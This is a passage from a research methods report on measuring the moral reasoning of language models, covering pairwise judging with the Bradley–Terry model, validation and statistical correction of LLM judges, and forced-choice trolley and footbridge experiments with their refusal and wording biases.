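These labels can also mislead researchers who use them to evaluate steering. Yuan and colleagues chose which parts of the network to alter partly by how closely those parts aligned with the words "deontology" and "utilitarianism". They then measured success by how often, and with what probability, the model produced those words. A method like this could change which theory the model names at the start of a sentence more than it changes the reasoning that follows. Researchers could test for this by deleting the opening phrase and having readers, or a judge, classify the rest.

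### Turning choices into a scale

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same dilemma and says which is more utilitarian, without having to interpret the points on a rating scale. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to debate arguments, notes that comparing two texts at a time also takes human annotators less effort than ranking a whole set.

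The usual way to convert such choices into a scale is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a position z and assumes that the probability of the judge choosing answer i over answer j is:

P(i over j) = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(zᵢ) + e^(zⱼ))

How often the judge chooses one answer over another depends only on the gap between their positions. If the gap is 0, the judge chooses each answer half the time, and if it is 1.10, the judge chooses the higher one three times out of four. A computer finds the positions that make the observed choices most probable.

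Suppose a judge compares the reasons in these three answers, 20 times for each pair:

| Answer | Position |
|---|---|
| A: "He has a right to his life, so I won't push him." | 0 |
| B: "He has a right to his life, but five deaths matter more." | 1.10 |
| C: "Five deaths are worse than one." | 2.20 |

The judge calls B more utilitarian than A in 15 of the 20 comparisons, C more utilitarian than B in 15, and C more utilitarian than A in 18. The positions in the table fit these results exactly. Researchers could have predicted the third result from the first two, because the two gaps of 1.10 add up to 2.20, which corresponds to 18 choices out of 20. They therefore don't need to compare every possible pair.

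Real choices may not fit the model so well. If the judge preferred B to A, C to B and A to C, each 15 times out of 20, the model would put all three answers at the same position. It would look as if the judge couldn't tell them apart, when its preferences were clear but circular. Researchers should compare the model's predictions with the actual choices before they report positions.

The distances are also easy to misread because they depend on how consistently the judge picks the same answer. A large gap means that the judge can reliably tell two answers apart, not that one is much more utilitarian. If the judge chose C every time, the best-fitting gap would be infinite, even if C were only slightly more utilitarian than B. Repeating the same comparison can make this worse, because the model treats each choice as independent evidence, but a judge that misreads an answer once will probably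 misread it again.

Comparing answers in pairs also takes more model calls than rating them individually. A thousand answers form 499,500 pairs. Even with only 20 comparisons per answer, researchers would need 10,000 comparisons, or 20,000 calls if they presented each pair to the judge in both orders. Rating each answer once would take 1,000 calls.

To compare models, researchers can place each model on the scale instead of placing every answer. *Counterfactual LLM-based Framework for Measuring Rhetorical Style* (2025) did this with personas. Its judge compared abstracts that different personas had written from the same scientific content, and chose the one with the stronger or more sensational claims. Each persona then received a single score for rhetorical strength. In a moral version, two models would answer the same dilemma and the judge would choose the more utilitarian answer. If the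 dilemmas differed, a model could look utilitarian just because the sacrifices in its dilemmas were easier to accept.

### Whether comparisons are steadier than ratings

The best evidence for comparisons comes from political texts. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models judge fear in survey answers about immigration, negativity in campaign advertisements and grandstanding in congressional hearings. Scales built from the models' pairwise comparisons were closer to human scales than the models' plain ratings from 1 to 9 were. The plain ratings clustered at a few values. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. But when the researchers averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, the ratings came closer to the human scales than the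 comparisons did. The human scales were also built from pairwise comparisons, which may have favoured the models' comparisons over their ratings.

Comparisons can also be less stable than absolute scores. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features to answers that appeal to judges but have nothing to do with quality. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers, but in 9% when it gave absolute scores. Loaded phrases such as "the greater good" could distract a judge of moral answers in the same way, especially if only one of the two answers contains them.

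Judges also tend to pick a winner where there may not be one. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) gave five models pairs of answers that took opposite sides on questions that divide people. The models compared the answers, with ties allowed, and also scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, with equal scores counting as a tie. On moral dilemmas, all five produced fewer ties when comparing than when scoring separately, by 11 to 58 percentage points. Some of the tied scores probably came from the coarse scale, so fewer ties isn't always a fault. The models were also judging the answers' quality, not their moral theory. But a judge that has to pick the more utilitarian of two equally utilitarian answers may well decide by length or style, and the Bradley–Terry model would treat that choice as a difference in how utilitarian they are. Researchers can allow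 ties and use a version of the model that accommodates them.

The order of the answers also matters. *Who can we trust?* (2026) describes a systematic position bias in language models' pairwise judgments and corrects for it before fitting the scale. Suppose a judge chooses answer A in 80% of calls when A comes first and in 40% when A comes second. Averaging the two rates gives 60% and removes a constant preference for the first position. But a judge that always chose the first answer would average 50%, the same as a judge that found the two answers equal. Researchers should therefore report how often swapping the answers changes the choice, as well as the average.

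None of these studies asked judges to compare answers by moral theory. They give good reason to try comparisons when ratings cluster, but researchers would need to test both methods on the same moral answers, against human judgments, to find out which is more consistent.

### More utilitarian than what?

Bradley–Terry positions have no fixed zero, because adding the same number to every score leaves the predicted choices unchanged (*MAUVE Scores for Generative Models*, 2022). The three answers above could just as well be at −5, −3.90 and −2.80. So the most utilitarian answer in a set may still be firmly deontological, and a model's position can't be compared with one from another study unless the two studies share some answers.

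Reference answers solve part of this problem. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) measured moral skill by having people compare answers to 12 short cases, with 2,016 comparisons planned. It used human answers as the reference, so each language model's score showed whether people preferred its answers to human ones. To measure how deontological or utilitarian answers are, philosophers could write several reference answers to each dilemma, some plainly deontological, some evenly balanced and some plainly utilitarian. If the judge compared every model with the same references, the meaning of a position near the balanced answers wouldn't depend on which other models were in the set.

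The judge also needs a definition of "more utilitarian". The constructed answer rejects the push for the sake of people's safety. Another answer might be "I would push him, because I promised the five men that I would protect them." This second answer has a more utilitarian verdict than the first but a less utilitarian reason. A judge without instructions could choose either, and could use a different standard for the next pair.

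Researchers who ask a judge to compare the reasons in two answers must still choose whether to compare the amount of utilitarian reasoning or its balance with deontological reasoning, as they must with ratings. They can measure the two kinds of reasoning separately by asking which answer relies more on welfare and which relies more on duty, then fitting a separate scale to the responses to each question.

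## Checking a judge when no answer key exists

No answer key shows whether an answer to the footbridge case deserves a 3 or a 4, so researchers compare the judge's ratings with those of other judges or people, or test the judge on texts whose moral theory they chose in advance. Each comparison catches different errors, so a good result on one is little evidence that the judge would do well on the others.

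### Judges that agree with one another

The easiest check is to run a second judge. Samway and colleagues took answers from nine tested models that had been labelled by Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini label them again. For each judge, they calculated every tested model's average balance of consequentialist and deontological reasons. The mean correlation between judges on these averages was 0.989, and no pair of judges fell below 0.987. Differences between tested models explained 98.3% of the variance in the averages and differences between judges only 0.5%, so the judges gave similar scores as well as similar rankings.

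This is good evidence that using Gemini as the judge made little difference to how those nine models compare, but much weaker evidence that the judges labelled single answers alike. Samway and colleagues chose the nine models for their diverse scores, from about −0.26 to 0.48, which makes them easier to rank than nine similar models. Averaging the scores also hides much of any disagreement between judges on single answers.

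Suppose two judges each rate the same 640 answers from every model on a 7-point scale, and their errors are independent with a standard deviation of 1.5. Suppose also that the true scores of one model's answers have a standard deviation of 1, and the models' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. The judges' ratings of single answers would correlate at 0.36, but their averages for each model would correlate at 0.99, because averaging over 640 answers removes almost all of the random error.

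Agreement between judges doesn't rule out errors they share. All the judges in the study worked from the same list of rationales. If all three labelled openly utilitarian reasoning "Egalitarianism", as Gemini did for the choice between two criminals and two women, the correlation of 0.989 would not reveal the mistake. Language models also learn from much the same text, so shared misreadings are likely enough to need a separate check.

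*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* used three judges, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama-3, which placed models' moral reasoning at average Kohlberg stages of 5.42, 5.47 and 5.35. The paper treats this as high agreement, but two judges can have the same average while disagreeing about every answer. The judges may also all overrate answers that use the language of rights and universal principles. The paper acknowledges this and calls for validation against human annotations. If training has taught models to sound morally mature, as the paper argues, judges with similar training are a poor safeguard. The judges' confidence averaged 0.87 for answers in the top two stages and 0.71 for stages 3 and 4, but we would expect that gap whether they were detecting mature reasoning or only its vocabulary.

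### Three kinds of agreement with people

Human raters can catch errors that all the judges share, if people don't make the same errors. But "the judge agrees with people" can refer to several statistics. In this invented example, people and three judges rate the same five answers.

| | Scores | Correlation with people | Same score as people | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | – | – | – |
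| Judge A | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 1.00 | 0 of 5 | +1 |
| Judge B | 3, 2, 4, 6, 5 | 0.80 | 1 of 5 | 0 |
| Judge C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 0.00 | 4 of 5 | −1 |

Judge A always scores one point too high. It ranks the answers correctly, and it would measure the difference between two models correctly if it added the same point to both, but it would make an evenly balanced model seem to lean utilitarian. Judge B gets the average right but is wrong about four answers out of five, so it is usable for describing a model but poor for picking out particular answers. Judge C is right about four answers and far off on the last, perhaps because it reversed the scale. A study that reported only one of the three statistics could make any of these judges look excellent.

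These figures also need to be compared with how well two people agree, since people don't agree perfectly either. *Tiny Moves* (2026), which uses a judge to find errors in hypotheses, has a design worth copying. Two people rated using the exact prompt the judge had received, without seeing each other's labels or the judge's. The researchers calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the two people, for each person with the judge, and for all three together. If the two people reach an alpha of only 0.5, a judge that reaches 0.5 with each of them agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other.

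When people and the judge get the same prompt, they all answer the same question, but they may also misread a vague prompt in the same way.

Most human samples cover too few models to show whether a judge gets model averages right. The students who checked Samway and colleagues' judge read answers from only two tested models. With two models, the correlation between human and judge averages can only be +1 or −1, unless the humans or the judge give both models the same average.

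### Texts written to order

Researchers can create an answer key of sorts by having a language model write texts that argue from a chosen theory. Lyu and colleagues did something similar when they built their deontological and utilitarian chatbots on GPT-4o. They report a validation study confirming that each chatbot reliably argued from its intended principles. That study checked the chatbots, but such texts can also test a judge, which is useless for this purpose if it can't tell the two chatbots apart.

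An and Du (2026), in *MoralReason*, produced a larger collection. They had Claude Sonnet 4 reason through each of 680 ambiguous scenarios as a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist, and then choose between two actions each time. In their evaluation scenarios, the utilitarian reasoning favoured the first action 58.5% of the time and the deontological reasoning 74.7% of the time, so the two must have favoured the same action in at least 33% of scenarios. Those pairs are especially useful for testing a judge of reasons, because the judge can't tell the theories apart by the chosen action.

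The label on such a text records what the writer was told to do, which the text may not reflect. Xu and Sun found that instructions separated Kantian from utilitarian reasoning but steering didn't, so labelling texts by the intended steering would have produced a bad answer key. People still need to read a sample to check that the texts match their labels.

A bigger problem is that texts written to order are usually extreme. The deontological ones refer to duties and the utilitarian ones to total welfare, so a judge could sort them by vocabulary alone. Even a judge that considers their meaning will appear more accurate on them than on ordinary answers, because the differences it has to detect are much larger. If half the texts should score 2 and half 6, and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 1, its scores will correlate with the correct ones at 0.89. If the true scores of ordinary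 answers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, the same errors will lower the correlation to 0.45.

Researchers need a judge mainly for mixed answers, so they should also write mixed texts for the test, leaving out the names of the theories. They may not know whether a text deserves a 3 or a 4, but they can write versions whose order they know. The first could say "I won't push him, because he has a right to his life". The second could add that pushing him would also make people afraid, and the third could make that fear the main reason and mention the right only briefly. A judge that scores reasons should rate each version as more utilitarian than the one before. The test should also include the constructed footbridge answer and other rule-utilitarian arguments that forbid the sacrifice.

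### Correcting the judge with a small human sample

*Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that most earlier work tried to build better judges, and proposes accepting that judges are biased and correcting for the bias. Anastasios Angelopoulos and four colleagues had introduced the technique, prediction-powered inference, in the journal *Science* in 2023. The judge rates every answer, and people rate a random sample of the same answers. The corrected average is:

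corrected average = judge's average on all answers + average of (human score − judge's score) on the sample

Suppose a judge rates 5,000 answers from one model and gives them an average of 4.8. People rate 100 of these answers, and their scores average 0.6 lower than the judge's. The gap has a standard deviation of 1.5. The corrected average is 4.8 − 0.6 = 4.2. The standard error of the gap is 1.5/√100 = 0.15, so the 95% interval extends about 0.3 either way, from 3.9 to 4.5. The judge's average adds almost nothing to the uncertainty because it covers so many answers. Having the judge rate 50,000 answers would hardly narrow the interval, while having people rate 400 would halve it.

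The same correction works for labels. In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that the correction is unbiased for yes-or-no labels at any sample size, without a separate estimate of how often the judge misses a label or wrongly assigns one. If a judge finds an appeal to rights in 60% of all answers, and on 100 checked answers it wrongly reports 16 and misses 4, the corrected share is 60 − (16 − 4) = 48%. The interval extends about 8 percentage points either way.

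The judge may save less human work than these examples suggest. Without a judge, the researchers could average the 100 human scores. If those had a standard deviation of 1.8, the interval would extend 0.35 either way, compared with 0.30 after correction. The judge's 5,000 ratings would narrow the interval about as much as 44 extra human ratings.

How much the judge's scores help depends on how closely they track human scores on individual answers. If human and judge scores are equally spread out and correlate at less than 0.5, the gap between them varies more than the human scores do, and the correction gives a wider interval than using the human scores alone. This can happen even when human and judge averages for each model are highly correlated.

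A refinement called PPI++ deals with weak judges by giving their scores a weight λ between 0 and 1:

corrected average = human average on the sample + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original correction, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. Researchers estimate λ from the data, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) explains that the estimate is near 1 for an accurate judge and near 0 for one that adds no information. In large samples, the result is at least as powerful as using the human ratings alone.

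The same paper cites Eyre and Madras's finding that prediction-powered inference performs poorly with very few human labels, sometimes worse than the classical method. The paper's software, evalstats, therefore requires at least 15 labelled items before it reports statistics from a judge. That is the minimum for the method to work, but it would rarely be enough for moral ratings, because with the same standard deviation of 1.5 the interval would extend about 0.8 either way.

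### A separate correction for each tested model

Comparing two models needs more precision than describing one, because both corrected averages are uncertain. If each has a standard error of 0.15, the difference has a standard error of 0.15 × √2 = 0.21, and its interval extends about 0.4 either way. So a model with a corrected average of 4.2 can't be distinguished from one at 4.5. Establishing a difference of a few tenths of a point would take far more labels, about 430 per model for an interval of 0.2 either way.

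When the aim is to compare models, the gap between human and judge scores has to be estimated separately for each one. A single gap estimated from all the models' answers needs fewer labels, but it shifts every model's score by the same amount, so any bias in the comparison remains. Suppose the judge gives models A and B the same average, 4.8, while people would give A 4.2 and B 4.8. A sample drawn equally from both models has an average gap of −0.3, and this correction puts both at 4.5, even though people would rate them 0.6 apart.

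A judge's error is likely to vary with the model being scored. One model may often defend rules by their effects on welfare, which a careless judge would rate as less utilitarian than it is, while another argues plainly from the number of lives. Models' answers also differ in length and vocabulary. In Xu and Sun's study, the gap between the two judges' Kantian scores differed from one tested model to another, so the judges can't both have had a constant bias.

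If both models answer the same dilemmas, researchers can make better use of their labels by having people rate both answers to each dilemma in the sample. The judge may make similar errors on both answers, and these errors partly cancel when the models are compared. If the gaps between the judge's and people's ratings correlate at 0.5 across paired answers, the interval for the difference between models shrinks from about ±0.42 to ±0.29 with the same 100 labels per model.

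### When people could reasonably give more than one rating

All of these methods treat the human score as the standard. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that many items have no single correct rating, because the text or the criteria are ambiguous or because people disagree on principle. They note that prediction-powered inference treats one human rating per item as a "gold label", meaning a known correct answer. If the way people give their ratings is misleading, the corrected result will also be misleading.

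Their main concern is the case where a rater finds two options reasonable but may choose only one. People and judges can have different habits in such cases. In the next example, also invented, 40 of 100 answers are plainly deontological, 30 are plainly utilitarian, and 30 could reasonably go either way. People choose "deontological" when in doubt.

| | Treats doubtful answers as | Plain errors | Matches people's labels | Share called utilitarian |
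|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Deontological | 0 | – | 30% |
| Judge D | Utilitarian | 0 | 70 of 100 | 60% |
| Judge E | Deontological | 15 | 85 of 100 | 15% |

A researcher who picked the judge that agrees more with people would pick judge E, even though E misses half of the plainly utilitarian answers and judge D never gives an unreasonable label. Correction would also lower D's 60% to 30%, as if D had made 30 mistakes.

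Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters for a "response set" of every option they consider reasonable. In the example, people would select both labels for the doubtful answers, and D would come out ahead. The researchers could then report that 30% of the answers are plainly utilitarian and another 30% arguably so. Another solution is to add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it whenever both labels are reasonable.

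The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports tests of nine commercial models on 11 real rating tasks. Judges chosen by the standard method performed as much as 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets.

Correction is still useful despite this objection, but the objection limits what the corrected number means. The number estimates the average score these raters would have given if they had read every answer under the same instructions. Because it describes the raters, it can be right even if no answer has a true score. If the claim is that users will find a model utilitarian, and the raters resemble users, this is the number the researchers want.

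Raters' competence also matters for the claim that a model argues as a utilitarian. Suppose a judge correctly gives a rule-utilitarian argument a 6 for its reasons, and lay raters mistakenly give it a 2. Correcting the judge with the raters' scores then moves the result away from the right answer. The interval does not reflect this error, because it accounts for chance in which answers people read but not for the choice of raters. Researchers can check how much that choice matters by having philosophers and lay readers rate the same sample and calculating the correction with each group's scores.

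### Tests for replacing annotators

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes a way to test whether a judge could replace a human annotator. The test sets aside one annotator at a time and checks whether the model matches the remaining annotators about as well as that person does. The model passes if this holds for at least half of the annotators. The test is attractive because it holds the judge to the standard of an ordinary annotator instead of perfect agreement. But it requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in crowdsourced annotation.

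*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. Its procedure repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human ratings of each, replaces one of the three with the judge's rating, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if, at the 5% significance level, replacing a person increases disagreement by no more than a tenth. For example, if people reach an alpha of 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so alpha may fall by at most 0.04.

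The researchers tested 18 language models as judges on 20 datasets. With the default prompt, which asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. With the best prompt for each combination, they passed in 95. The dataset mattered more than the judge or the prompt. Every judge passed on one set of restaurant reviews, and none passed with the default prompt on a set about persuasion. A judge that passed on other datasets therefore needs a new test on moral answers.

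The dataset closest to this subject is Scruples, which contains ethical judgments of real-life anecdotes. Agreement among three people was low, with an alpha of only 0.38. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.45, while replacing one with Llama 3.2 3B lowered it to 0.08. But those annotators judged conduct, and a model that predicts people's verdicts on conduct may still be bad at recognising the theory behind an argument.

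Two results support the test. In simulations with 100 items, it accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than the simulated people and fewer than 5% of those that were less accurate. One of the real datasets, a collection of images, also has an answer key. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people on this dataset passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

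Omar and colleagues warn that no test of this kind can detect errors the judge shares with the annotators, so a judge that passes may still be wrong. A judge can also pass by following the majority. On a dataset about the safety of conversations, four models passed when the researchers pooled all annotators, but only one passed in each of 13 demographic groups. A study of moral theories could run the test separately for philosophers and lay readers, but it would need at least three raters per answer from each group.

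The test also means little if people barely agree. Below an alpha of about 0.1, even random labels can pass, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when people reach an alpha of at least 0.2. Many existing checks couldn't use it because it requires at least three annotators. Samway and colleagues had two, and Keshmirian and colleagues had two readers per argument.

### What a sound validation would contain

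Suppose a study compares two models, and a judge rates 5,000 answers from each. The researchers would first settle the judge's prompt using practice answers. If they revise the prompt after seeing the validation labels, the judge will look more accurate on the labeled answers than on the rest, so they will need new labels.

They would then draw 150 answers at random from each model, pairing them by dilemma where possible. Three people suited to the claim would rate all 300 without knowing which model wrote an answer or how the judge scored it. Following the judge's instructions, each rater would give a best score and any other scores they thought reasonable. At a minute and a half per answer, the 900 ratings would take 22.5 hours. If the gap between judge and people has a standard deviation of 1.5, the ratings would estimate the difference between the models to within about 0.34 either way,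 or somewhat better with paired answers. Averaging three raters' scores should also make the gap less variable than using one rater.

The report would first give the human annotators' agreement with one another, since low agreement among them means that the rubric needs work, and then the judge's agreement with them. For each tested model, it would give the judge's average bias, its correlation with the annotators on single answers, the share of exact matches and the result of a replacement test. It would show uncorrected and corrected averages side by side, with intervals.

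A random sample may contain few difficult answers, so the researchers would add a second set of texts written to mix deontological and utilitarian reasoning, rule-utilitarian arguments, and real answers on which two judges disagree. This set would show where the judge fails, but they would have to leave it out of the correction because its answers aren't typical of either model. The measured gap applies only to one version of the judge, one prompt and one tested model, so changing any of these would require new human ratings.

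## Making the tested model choose between two options

In a forced choice, the tested model answers a dilemma by picking one of a few fixed options, so nobody has to interpret prose. The researcher decides in advance which option counts as utilitarian, sends the same prompt many times in fresh conversations and counts the picks. If a share p of n answers is utilitarian, the 95% interval is roughly:

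p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With p = 30% and n = 1,000, the interval runs from 27% to 33%. It reflects only how much the model's answers to that one prompt vary from run to run, so extra runs don't show how the model would answer other dilemmas. For that reason, Huang (2026) calculated the intervals in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by resampling the dilemmas, although the study collected 1.35 million answers from ten models. The main analysis had only 18 dilemmas.

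Forced choice needs no judge or rubric, and a short program can count the answers. But it discards reasons and qualifications, so the constructed footbridge answer, which appeals to people's safety, and an answer that cites the man's right to his life both become "No". It also excludes third options. In a pilot for *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025), models could favour themselves, favour others or choose a balanced option, and every model chose the balanced option every time. The researchers then removed that option, so their final test shows which extreme a model picks when the balanced option is unavailable. The design of *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) could measure the effect of excluding options, because one group of people chose between two responses to each dilemma and another group chose from four.

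### Did ChatGPT become more utilitarian?

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem before answering). They sent each prompt to each model 1,000 times. The trolley prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and then told the model to answer only yes or no and to give the number of people who would die. The footbridge prompt had the same form.

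In March 2026, Himmelreich sent the same prompts to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two reasoning models, o3-mini and o3. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so only GPT-4o appears in both studies. The table gives percentages of all answers, except in the last column, which was calculated for this report and leaves out evasive answers and refusals.

| Dilemma and model | Yes | No | Evasive | Refused | Yes, among clear answers |
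|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 41.5 | 30.7 | 26.1 | 1.7 | 57 |
| Trolley, o1-mini (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 99.2 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 100 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o (Himmelreich) | 30.3 | 20.7 | 35.3 | 13.7 | 59 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini (Himmelreich) | 99.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 99 |
| Trolley, o3-mini (Himmelreich) | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 (Himmelreich) | 87.2 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 12.3 | 100 |
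| Footbridge, GPT-4o (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 0.0 | 89.0 | 9.2 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Footbridge, o1-mini (Pfeffer and colleagues) | 40.1 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 33.1 | 67 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o (Himmelreich) | 0.1 | 96.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini (Himmelreich) | 7.7 | 92.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini (Himmelreich) | 3.4 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 88.5 | 30 |
| Footbridge, o3 (Himmelreich) | 10.2 | 37.1 | 0.3 | 52.4 | 22 |

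Since o1-mini answered yes far more often than GPT-4o in both dilemmas, Pfeffer and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT had become more utilitarian as its logical abilities grew. They also warned that they had not varied the prompts or tried other dilemmas. Himmelreich found the same ordering, with both newer reasoning models answering yes more often than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o-mini, which isn't a reasoning model, answered yes in the lever dilemma 99% of the time, so reasoning isn't necessary for that answer.

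Himmelreich then varied the prompt, collecting 100 answers for each wording. One version reversed the order of "Yes or No", one described the case instead of naming it, and one asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table gives the percentage of yes answers, with evasions and refusals in brackets where they exceed 5%.

| Dilemma and model | Original | Order reversed | Case described | "Is it morally permissible?" |
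|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley, GPT-4o | 14 (69) | 14 (72) | 100 | 99 |
| Trolley, GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 88 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3-mini | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trolley, o3 | 86 (14) | 94 (6) | 94 (6) | 97 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Footbridge, GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 0 | 0 | 92 |
| Footbridge, o3-mini | 2 (86) | 2 (52) | 71 | 53 |
| Footbridge, o3 | 5 (55) | 6 (28) | 43 (30) | 9 |

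In the trolley case, the gap between GPT-4o and the reasoning models disappears in the last two columns. The footbridge finding partly holds. When the prompt described the case, o3-mini endorsed pushing the man 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the other two models never did. But GPT-4o-mini has the highest footbridge figure in the table, 92%.

The original comparison may also have used an unusual reasoning model. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, which used dilemmas about self-driving cars, found that o1-mini had an extreme preference for saving the larger group, while the full o1 model behaved much like GPT-4o.

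### Refusals

A refusal lowers the share of yes answers just as a "No" does when it is counted in the total. Pfeffer and colleagues reported refusals separately in their table and left them out of their graph. Leaving them out raises o1-mini's share of yes answers on pushing the man from 40% to 60%, and leaving out evasive answers too would raise it to 67%.

The way researchers count refusals can also change which model looks more utilitarian. On the original footbridge prompt, GPT-4o-mini said yes in 7.7% of all responses and o3-mini in 3.4%. Counting only clear answers reverses the order, with 8% for GPT-4o-mini and 30% for o3-mini. The 30% comes from only 115 answers. If o3-mini had answered clearly the other 885 times, its overall share of yes answers could have been anything from 3% to 92%.

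Some refusals probably come from safety training. "Should I push the person off the bridge?" could come from someone about to hurt somebody. According to Himmelreich's supplement, o1-mini treated it as a real question 28 times in the original data and recommended mental health resources.

Himmelreich also attributes GPT-4o's refusals in the trolley case to the words "Should I". They can't be the whole cause, because GPT-4o said yes every time to the version that described the case and kept those words. In some of its evasive answers to the original prompt, GPT-4o requested details of the scenario, so naming the dilemma without describing it probably mattered too. The described and permissibility versions also dropped the request for a number of deaths, which makes their effects harder to interpret. However, GPT-4o still gave evasive answers 44% of the time to another prompt that named the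 case and used "Should I" but didn't ask about deaths. The most likely trigger is therefore the combination of naming the case without describing it and asking for advice.

Himmelreich also suggests that the refusals hid a utilitarian disposition. One result in the supplement counts against this. When asked "Should you pull the lever?", GPT-4o gave a clear answer 97 times out of 100, and 59 of those answers were "No".

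Researchers can try to prevent refusals. The prompt in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) restricts the model's vocabulary to A or B and forbids answers that start with "I cannot". *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (2026) instead uses a follow-up message asking the model to choose. Both methods produce more data, but they can replace a considered refusal with a forced choice. Pfeffer and colleagues note that withholding a yes or no may reflect real moral ambiguity.

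Reporting yes, no, evasive and refused answers separately avoids this problem, but it requires some of the interpretation that forced choice was meant to remove. For example, many of GPT-4o's answers began with an apology and then discussed the dilemma. Counting these as refusals would raise its refusal rate on the trolley prompt from 13.7% to 43.6%, though the shares of yes and no would stay the same.

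### Order, labels and the word "yes"

A model may choose an option for its position or label rather than its content. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, gave 50,000 dilemmas about self-driving cars to Llama 2 7B. When they renamed "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", the model almost always chose B or gave an invalid answer, and nearly all its apparent preferences about whom to save reversed. The original method for generating the dilemmas had also put some kinds of people under one label more often than the other, so a habit of choosing one label could look like a moral preference.

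Researchers can correct for position bias by putting each option in each position equally often. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) swaps two actions between the labels 1 and 2, and rotates sets of four options through all four positions. This doubles the number of prompts for pairs and quadruples it for sets of four. As with a judge's pairwise comparisons, researchers also need to report how often the model chooses the same option after the swap.

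Another problem with yes-or-no questions is that models can favour one of the words. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, found that most of the models they tested leaned towards "no" in moral dilemmas, so the models' advice flipped with the wording of the question. People didn't show this bias. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and traced the bias to the training that turns a model into a chatbot. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also found this lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

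The opposite habit, answering yes, may explain some of GPT-4o-mini's answers. It told the user to pull the lever in all 100 answers to the original prompt. But when Himmelreich also asked "Should I NOT pull the lever?", where "yes" means leaving it alone, GPT-4o-mini said yes 91 times. Its answers to the original prompt are therefore poor evidence that it is utilitarian.

Asking the question both ways separates the model's leaning from its habit. In Huang's notation, p₊ is the share of answers that endorse the sacrifice when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ is the share when "no" endorses it. Then:

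- leaning: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
- pull of the wording: b = p₊ − p₋

The leaning and the pull both range from −1 to 1. For GPT-4o-mini, p₊ is 1.00 and p₋ is 0.09, so the leaning is 0.09 and the pull is 0.91. For o3-mini, which endorsed pulling the lever every time under both questions, the leaning is 1 and the pull is 0.

These figures can't show whether GPT-4o-mini favoured the word "yes" or the first option, because "yes" came first in both prompts. Huang separated the two by asking models whether they approved or opposed an action, with "yes" printed first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. With "yes" first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended thinking had a pull of −0.91, meaning it tended to say no whether asked if it approved or opposed the action. The word accounted for −0.70 of this and the position for −0.21, so with "no" first the pull would be −0.49.

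Huang then replaced yes and no with neutral labels such as A and B, and found that some models tend to affirm whatever the question proposes. Under neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna, run without reasoning, had a pull of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict, which the ordinary yes-or-no test would have missed because it showed a pull of only −0.08. Separating all these effects takes eight versions of each question. All 23 model configurations showed at least one of the effects, though they were small in Claude Opus 5 at maximum reasoning.

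Clear-cut dilemmas can hide a model's sensitivity to wording. Huang describes the chance of endorsing the sacrifice as:

p± = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ ± m)/s))

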